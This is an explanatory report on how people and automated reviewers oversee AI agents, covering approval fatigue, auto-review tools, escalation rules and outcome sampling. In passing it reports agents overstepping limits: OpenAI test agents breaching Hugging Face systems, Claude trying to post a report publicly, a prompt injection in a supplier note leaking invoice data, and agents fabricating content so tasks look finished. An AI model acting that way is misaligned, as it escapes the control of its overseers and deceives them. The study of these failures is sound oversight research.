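| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A second, human check would have added little, as the right-hand side of the table shows. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, or about 5%. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the automated reviewer's, people would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16. They caught fewer, so those commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if they knew about the automated check. They might check less carefully because they trusted it, or do better if the software brought them only the doubtful cases.

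The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests pile up. A refund reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each request would get through 50 in under 13 minutes.

Fatigue within a session cannot be the main explanation, however, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. More breaks might bring the share that reviewers reject back towards 17%, which would still be poor. Some testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command or cared what happened in an artificial environment.

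There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% catch rate applies to human approval in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement promoting it. The testers were not working on their own code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have read the prompt more carefully. Anthropic also did not report how often people or the automated reviewer stopped harmless commands in the experiment. Finally, judging a shell command takes technical knowledge, while an experienced employee can judge a refund without it.

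The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the comparison's main lesson, that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. He also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

### What approval rates reveal

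Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber quoted an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it says most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone is not enough to judge how carefully reviewers read. If the refund agent gets 99.5% of its 10,000 daily decisions right, a perfect reviewer will approve 9,950, and so will a careless one who rejects 50 at random. A high rejection rate would not be reassuring either. If reviewers rejected 3% of proposals, they would turn down 300 a day. Only 50 of the agent's decisions are wrong, so at least 250 of those rejections would affect customers whom the agent had treated correctly.

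A company can tell whether reviewers are paying attention only if it already knows the right answer to some of the requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known errors to the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If the refund company planted 20 bad claims a day and the reviewers caught three, it would know that approval was working about as badly as in Anthropic's experiment, whatever the approval rate.

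Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. This suggests that people do engage with a proposal when it arrives rarely and concerns the direction of the work. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, or because reading it made them realise that their original request was unclear. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the rejected plans would have done any harm, so the 39% doesn't measure how well users catch harmful plans.

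Many users have also arranged to receive fewer requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command, and a further 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python code. At some point, 62% had switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

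A company that requires approval may therefore not be getting it. If refund reviewers had a similar button, the log might show that a named employee approved thousands of payments they never saw. Salerno and colleagues warn tool designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue.

In their survey, 107 respondents answered questions about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, since people seldom like to report carelessness. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

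### Better screens and fewer questions

Yan's results are more favourable to approval. The study had 113 participants with no professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that exceeded the request, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

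Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the session ended after 18 prompts, well before the point where Anthropic's testers did worst. Unwanted actions were also common, at 7 in 18, whereas a refund reviewer would see one wrong decision in 200.

The kind of action mattered greatly. Only 7 of the 34 people let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Refund reviewers might similarly approve an unauthorised goodwill voucher because it looks helpful.

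Yan also tested whether people do better with fewer prompts. Another 35 participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreach they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action. They approved 67% of the prompts for unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the other group.

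The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned some late recruits to the rules group without randomising, and that group's members saw different sets of prompts. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people automatically become attentive again when they see fewer prompts.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the review of coding agents' actions and found that reviewing every action can let more dangerous ones through than reviewing only the riskiest. Turan assumed that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. In a test set of 125 actions, with that number set at 50, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 72% of actions let 22% through.

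Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. Still, the model illustrates a risk that a refund company should consider. A fraudster could submit dozens of small, valid claims to wear the reviewers down before sending a false one.

People also approve bad actions for reasons other than fatigue. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers only 12 decisions each, which left little time to grow tired. Half of the decisions were on unsafe requests, and participants shown a conventional prompt still approved 55% of those. The prompts often lacked the information participants needed.

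In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so the reviewer cannot tell from them that the file contains the raw rows. A refund reviewer would have the same difficulty with a $40 payment on a valid order if the screen did not show that the customer had already received a replacement.

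Hossain and colleagues compared four screens, with 20 people using each:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
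| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came with the extra information. The consequence statement appeared to help further, but the uncertainty range for its advantage over the log includes zero. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both the log screen and the consequence screen.

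The better screens also made people reject more of the legitimate requests. If the refund reviewers turned down 14% of correct decisions, as people did with the last screen, they would block about 1,400 a day to catch some of the 50 wrong ones. They would probably be less suspicious than the participants, who had reason to expect trouble because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe.

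More information can also raise reviewers' confidence without making their decisions more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and were more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants tested the agent's work but left out the check that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A manager therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when they are unable to judge the work well.

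Some remedies concern the reviewer's job more than the screen. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company has to slow the agent down, pause less important work or add staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks and keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from an approval. For example, an employee whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly should not approve them. These measures are sensible, but their effect on how often reviewers catch agents' bad actions has not yet been measured.

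### Where approval is worth its cost

The case for approval is strongest when the action is rare, the possible loss is large and nobody can undo it. The arithmetic of the refund agent shows why. Reviewing a decision pays for itself when the loss it prevents on average exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time:

share of decisions that are wrong × catch rate × loss from a wrong decision > cost of one review

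Suppose reviewers cost $30 an hour and a wrong decision on an ordinary claim loses the company $40. A 15-second review then costs 12.5 cents, and with 0.5% of decisions wrong, the expected loss is 20 cents a claim. Reviewers would have to catch more than 62.5% of the mistakes to justify their time, which is slightly more than Yan's participants caught and far more than Anthropic's testers did.

For a $2,000 claim with the same error rate, the expected loss is $10. A five-minute review costs $2.50, so it breaks even if the reviewer catches 25% of errors. If 20 such claims arrived each day, reviewing them would take 100 minutes. This leaves out the cost of delays and wrongly rejected claims, but those would have to be large to change the result.

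Official and industry advice follows similar reasoning. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight still works. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* proposes letting low-risk steps go ahead with logging and a later check, but requiring explicit approval for high-impact ones. In the article that reports its testers' 13.6% catch rate, Anthropic tells customers who make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure that "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself".

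Anthropic's advice is for someone who knows the system, has chosen to look because the stakes are high, and will have to deal with the consequences. The testers in the experiment met a single clearly dangerous command among routine prompts, in a project that wasn't theirs. The person Anthropic has in mind may well do better, although none of these experiments measured how much better. Making approval requests rare is unlikely to be enough, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. The employee who approves the $2,000 refunds also needs the customer's history, enough time to read it and the authority to refuse.

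Irreversible actions need the most care because a later check can't undo them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent. Their examples also show that people can approve a harmful action without knowing it. A developer who approves an ordinary-looking command to build a program, for instance, can't tell from the prompt that a malicious component will copy a password file while the command runs.

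Zhong and colleagues make more actions reversible so that fewer need prior approval. Their file system holds the agent's changes in a temporary state until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage itself, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate.

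A refund company could do something similar by releasing the day's payments in the evening, which would leave several hours to cancel mistakes. This would not work for information, because the company cannot take back a customer's address once the agent has emailed it to the wrong person. The company might therefore require approval for the 20 largest refunds and for any message that sends personal data to a new recipient. The agent would then settle almost all other claims without asking anyone.

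## Supervision by exception

Under supervision by exception, the agent acts without asking and carries on unless someone intervenes. If the employee supervising an agent that issues refunds goes to lunch, any wrong refunds go through, whereas under approval all refunds would wait until the employee returned.

Under supervision by exception, a company's safety depends on its ability to notice trouble. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026), the breach ran for three days before OpenAI's security team realised that its own agents were responsible.

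A person can become involved in four ways: the agent reaches a fixed boundary, the agent asks for help, an automated reviewer blocks one of its actions, or somebody watching interrupts it. Most products combine several of these.

### Fixed boundaries

Suppose the refund agent's boundary is $200, the most it may pay by itself. It must escalate any larger claim, which means handing the decision to an employee.

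A boundary can allow some actions, forbid others, and require approval for the rest. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the network rules for the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Codex may contact expected destinations, can't contact ones OpenAI has ruled out, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The refund company could similarly let its agent return money to the card the customer paid with, forbid it to pay in gift cards, and have it ask before sending money to a new bank account. Some boundaries limit how long an agent works alone. GitHub lets users of its command-line agent cap the number of times it may continue without them, for example at 10.

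A fixed boundary lets everyone know beforehand which cases will reach a person, but it stops only the cases somebody anticipated. If refunds above $200 need approval, an employee has to review a $2,000 refund even when it is correct, while a mistaken $40 refund goes out without review.

Developers who use coding agents appear to want more than fixed limits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 of them, and 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, which a rule can often identify from the file's location. But 57% also wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous, which a rule can't easily detect.

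### When the agent asks for help

To ask at the right time, an agent has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong and weigh that against the cost of a person's time. DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, express this as a rule. If the agent's decision has a probability *p* of being right, acting alone costs on average (1 − *p*) × the loss from a mistake. Asking costs one review. The agent should therefore ask when

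*p* < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ loss from a mistake)

If a five-minute review costs $2.50 and a wrong decision costs $40, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 93.75% sure. For a $2,000 claim, the threshold rises to 99.875%. The rule assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate and that the reviewer always finds the right answer, which the experiments on approval make doubtful.

The refund agent is right 99.5% of the time. If it were equally confident about every $40 claim, it would never ask about one, and all its mistakes would go through. The rule is useful only if the agent can tell doubtful claims from ordinary ones.

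DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel guest would cancel. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical prediction was in that type of case, then asked whether it would act on its own answer or escalate. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once the accuracy passed about 53%. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, did so only at about 91%. A company that replaced its agent's model could therefore find its review queue much longer or shorter, even if its rules stayed the same. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

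Instructions can help an agent decide when to escalate. When DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini the relative costs of mistakes and escalations and let it reason for longer, it made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%.

An agent may also fail to notice that it lacks information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of a set of software and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague for these facts, but the colleague answered only questions about what was missing or obscured. With all the facts supplied, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks. When they had to ask, the best solved 39%. The worst solved 5%, having asked about only 14% of the gaps.

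Today's models are more capable, but these models could already do most of the tasks when nothing was missing, so a lack of capability was not what held them back. Training may matter more. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it got better at both asking and finishing the tasks.

The refund agent's policy might mention only buyers, leaving a gap when a customer who received the lamp as a gift wants the money herself. If the agent guesses, its decision looks like any other in the log, so nobody has a reason to examine it.

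### Automated reviewers in place of people

An automated reviewer can approve or block actions in place of a person. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It stopped far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's 1,053 testers did. After a block, Claude Code usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval.

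In a case Anthropic describes from its own offices, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. A company can also set fixed rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, these rules take effect before the automated reviewer makes any decision.

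The reviewer sometimes blocks harmless actions and lets dangerous ones through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in tests, the reviewer blocked fewer than one in 200 actions from employees' ordinary work. It missed about one in six of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond the user's request. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Anthropic called the mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every request carefully.

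Anthropic later compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference favours automated review, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The comparison also excludes sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

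OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands without permission, and the reviewer checks its requests to act outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

| What happened | Actions |
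|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Approved by the automated reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, a person would have received 720 requests instead of 3. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer caught about nine in ten actions that went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security. It examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so if the refund company used the same arrangement with a $200 boundary, the reviewer would never see a wrong $40 payment.

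Cursor, another coding tool, runs each action through a list of permitted commands, then a sandbox, then an automated reviewer, which can pass the decision to the user. Cursor reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Its forum announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls the feature "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Readers can't use the vendors' percentages to rank their reviewers, because each reviewer examines a different selection of actions.

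GitHub has been more cautious about letting software approve finished code. Its Copilot reviewer has been able to approve proposed code changes since September 2026, but the feature is off unless the customer turns it on, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

Automated review of agents' actions, by contrast, became a default within months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a preview for one subscription type. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, although scripted runs and the configuration for US health-privacy rules still started with manual approval. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that Cursor's documentation listed automated review as the default by June.

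Vendors are partly responsible for users' move away from manual approval. In a forum thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a Cursor user complained that the software kept switching to automated review. According to the reply, the approval window had a pre-ticked box that changed the mode whenever the user clicked "Run".

Some companies still have people review certain actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, describes an engineer at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro who had built his own version of auto mode. It approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. A refund company might make the same exception for unusual letters to customers, because it can't take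 them back.

### Two false alarms for every real one

Suppose the refund company adds an automated reviewer that catches 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. Both rates are assumptions, but they are not far from the vendors' figures for coding agents. Of the 50 wrong decisions a day, the reviewer flags 45 and misses 5. It also flags about 100 of the 9,950 correct decisions. Employees therefore receive about 145 cases a day, and more than two thirds of them are false alarms.

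The false alarms outnumber the real ones because correct decisions are so much more common. The share also depends on how good the agent is, as the same reviewer would produce very different queues for agents with other error rates:

| Decisions the agent gets wrong | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are false | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 17% | 50 |
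| 0.5% | 45 | 100 | 69% | 5 |
| 0.05% | 4 or 5 | 100 | 96% | 0 or 1 |

If the company improves its agent without changing the reviewer, mistakes affect fewer customers, but almost all the alarms that employees handle are false. Making the reviewer less sensitive would shorten the queue but let more errors through.

This recreates approval fatigue on a smaller scale. The employee who handles the queue finds nothing wrong with most cases and may start to release them by habit. A queued case is still much more likely to be wrong than a request under approval of every refund, where only one in 200 is. But in Yan's experiment with standing rules, people who received fewer prompts did not check them more carefully.

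A flagged payment is only on hold, so the employee still has to notice the error. A reviewer with a 90% catch rate flags 45 of the day's 50 errors and misses 5. If employees recognise 60% of the flagged errors, about the rate in Yan's group that approved every action, they stop 27. The other 18 go through, along with the 5 the reviewer missed. If employees do as badly as Anthropic's testers, they stop 6, and 44 errors reach customers.

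Supervision by exception can still be better value. Scale Labs' *The Cost of Reliable AI* multiplies the cost of each review by the share of cases that people review, then adds the cost of the model. At $30 an hour, spending five minutes on each of the 145 flagged refunds costs about $360 a day, while spending 15 seconds on each of the 10,000 requests costs $1,250. If employees catch 60% of the errors they see under either system, they stop 27 errors under supervision by exception and 30 under approval. They might well catch more under supervision by exception, because they have 20 times as long for each case. The formula leaves out losses from mistakes that nobody catches, which the company should also add.

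### When nobody answers

An escalation is useful only if somebody responds to it. If nobody does, current products differ in whether the software waits, stops, goes ahead or finds its own answer.

Claude Code ends a scripted run, where nobody is there to ask, if its reviewer has blocked too many actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar limit in Codex, which abandons the current stretch of work after three denials in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews. Codex treats a review that times out differently from a denial, and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe.

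Microsoft's programming tool VS Code offers two modes that skip approval. Under "Bypass Approvals", according to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, the agent still stops and waits when it needs an answer to continue. Under "Autopilot", according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), the software answers such questions automatically, so the agent keeps working but its questions no longer reach a person.

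Users have good reason to want this. At 10 p.m., an engineer at Nuro started an agent that worked until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. If it had stopped at 10:15 with a question, he would have lost the night's work.

When no one answers a case from the refund agent, holding the payment is usually safest. A customer with a valid claim has to wait, but no money goes out. The company could send the case to a second employee after a few hours. If it instead released held payments automatically at the end of the day, it would be using step 6 of the 1978 scale, in which the computer gives a person limited time to object and then acts. It would also pay claims that its reviewer had flagged as doubtful, and it would pay the most of them on the busiest days.

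### People who watch and interrupt

A person can also supervise an agent by watching it work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how this supervision changes as users gain experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, but users could switch on full auto-approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

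More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than people interrupted it.

Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from checking each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Beginners rarely need to interrupt, and Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions with experience as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

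That is plausible, but other explanations fit the same figures. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings steered beginners towards approval. The switch to auto-approval alone could also raise the number of interruptions, because a user who approves each action can reject a bad one, whereas a user on auto-approval has to interrupt. Anthropic also reports the two trends separately, so the people who auto-approve most may not be the ones who interrupt most.

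Users interrupted mostly for ordinary reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Similarly, developers in Wu and colleagues' study most often said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

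The number of interruptions also can't show how vigilant people are. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats that fall as good news too, which is reasonable because a better agent needs less correction. Judging the supervision would require knowing how many harmful actions people failed to stop, which the study doesn't measure. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* drew a less favorable conclusion from the same data, that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

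Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy were more careful in other ways. These developers also tended to approve actions without close review more often, with a significant link in 48 of 77 comparisons, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. The findings come from developers' own accounts of their habits and don't show how closely anyone watches a running agent, but they count against the idea that people make up for granting more freedom by watching more carefully.

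Watching agents is also tiring. Although 83% of the developers said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones and 2 preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from Stanford University, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported, while users interrupted it more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Developers who share their sessions may not be typical, but the results suggest that companies can't rely on the agent to ask for help.

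The median turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds, so someone who looked away to answer an email could miss all of it. One turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and few people will watch a screen that long for something that probably won't happen.

Users mostly corrected the agent after it had finished its turn. They did this for about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. A programmer can usually still discard bad code at that point, but the refund company would already have sent the money.

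## Review of outcomes after the work is done

Under outcome review, the agent finishes the job before anyone looks at it. A person then checks all or a sample of the results, and the company corrects what it can. Nobody has to answer an alarm or watch the agent work, so an employee can check the results at any convenient time. The drawback is that any mistakes have already reached customers by then.

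Suppose the refund agent settles 70,000 claims in a week and logs each one. For the Friday review, software picks 300 of them at random, and an employee compares each decision with the order, the customer's message and the returns policy. The employee finds that the agent refunded one customer twice. The company asks for the money back and searches the log for other double payments. If they all involve orders split across two parcels, the company can send such orders to an employee until the developers fix the fault.

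With 0.5% of decisions wrong, the agent makes 350 mistakes a week, and the sample contains one or two of them. Correcting only those would make almost no difference to customers. Most of the benefit of the review comes from finding similar mistakes and changing the agent's boundaries.

The reviewer also needs records that the agent did not write. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compared agents with people in several occupations, found that agents commonly fabricated content to make a task look finished. Agents have improved since then, but a bank's record of a payment is still better evidence than the agent's note that it paid.

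A record of the agent's steps can reveal errors that reviewers might miss in the result. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people reviewed tasks an agent had completed. One error was hard to see in the final output, but a display of the workflow showed that a necessary connection between two steps was missing. The display helped less when the agent had accepted a fictional place on a CV as a real European location, because the steps looked normal.

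Companies keep such records outside engineering too. Garner Health has given Claude Code to all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager told Vorwerck that letting everyone build their own workflows without telemetry (the automatic record of what the software does) would be "very dangerous".

### Before release or after the effect

The Nuro engineer whose agent worked overnight found three pull requests in the morning. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's main code that takes effect only when someone merges it. The engineer could still reject the agent's changes, so reviewing a finished change before merging it is a form of approval before action. But once the refund agent has paid a claim, a reviewer who disagrees can only try to get the money back.

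In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide from the software company PostHog, Yoon (2026) treats unmerged code as easy to undo because the agent can try again if the reviewer dislikes the draft. The reviewer can also run the finished code, which is impossible with a plan.

A company can also observe results before they take effect. A PostHog engineer who used an agent to rewrite the software that interprets every database query barely read the new code. He relied on automated checks, and the company ran the new version alongside the old one, in "shadow mode", before switching over in stages. The refund company could do the same by letting employees settle claims for two weeks while the agent records what it would have decided. This would show how often the agent and the employees disagree without putting any money at risk, but the employees would have to do all the work in the meantime.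 Limiting the trial to a few hundred claims a day would reduce that work.

### How well people judge finished work

Mistakes can be hard to find even when the reviewer sees the whole result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks did not reveal. Although the researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

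Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is presumably repair time, so it doesn't prove that longer reviews find more defects. Programming skill seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

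Halfway through the session, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but telling reviewers what they missed is easy enough for a company to try.

However, the extra vigilance may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that the refund reviewer, who will seldom see an error, may not stay vigilant.

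Studies of other kinds of work found that people caught errors at similar rates. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge answers that an agent had found on the web, using three displays. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the figures don't establish which display is best. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

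In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Automated tests can check every result, but only for faults someone thought to test for. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers would reject many agent-written changes that pass a well-known benchmark's tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, thinks better instructions to the agents could solve many of the remaining problems.

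### What a random sample can establish

If 0.5% of the refund agent's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of containing no mistakes. A manager who checks 100 random decisions every Friday would therefore find nothing wrong in about three weeks out of five, although the agent makes 350 mistakes every week. If the error rate doubled to 1%, the sample would still contain no mistakes 37% of the time, so the manager could easily miss the change.

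A random sample with no errors puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. If 1% of decisions were wrong, 300 random checks would find no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding none in 300 checks therefore supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1%. In general, the limit is 3 divided by the number of checks, a rule of thumb that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To support a rate below 0.5%, the company would need about 600 checks with no errors.

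The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing medical evidence, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If refund reviewers recognised only 44% of errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, finding no errors in 300 checks would support only the conclusion that the error rate is below about 2.3%. The chance of finding an error in a sample of 100 would fall from 39% to about 20%.

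False alarms make the estimated error rate too high. If reviewers objected to 10% of correct decisions, the company would believe that its agent got about a tenth of its decisions wrong. A second person should confirm each apparent error before the company calculates the error rate.

Sampling takes much less time than looking at every request, even when each check is careful. At five minutes each, 300 checks a week take 25 hours, while spending 15 seconds on every request takes 42 hours a day.

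*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a way to use outcome reviews to choose a rule for when an agent may release an answer by itself. The organisation first decides the highest error rate it will accept among answers released this way, and how much risk it will accept of choosing a rule that exceeds that rate. Experts then grade answers from a pilot. The method tests all the candidate rules together and, from those that pass, selects the one expected to let the agent release the most answers.

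Suppose the refund company wants an error rate below 1% and is considering spending limits of $50, $100 and $200. Testing three limits gives it three chances to be misled by a lucky sample. The simplest correction is to divide the accepted 5% risk by three, which raises the number of clean checks needed for each limit from about 300 to about 410. The checks must also come from claims the agent could settle under that limit, because a clean record on $40 lamps is weak evidence of how the agent will handle $180 coats.

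### Rare and grave mistakes

The number of random checks needed to find even one failure rises steeply as failures become rarer:

| Share of work that fails | Checks for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 460 | 919 |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 | about 23,000 | about 46,000 |

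The first three rows come from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which proposes that auditors question researchers at AI companies to find out whether they understand the work AI produced for them. The last two rows use the same formula with lower failure rates.

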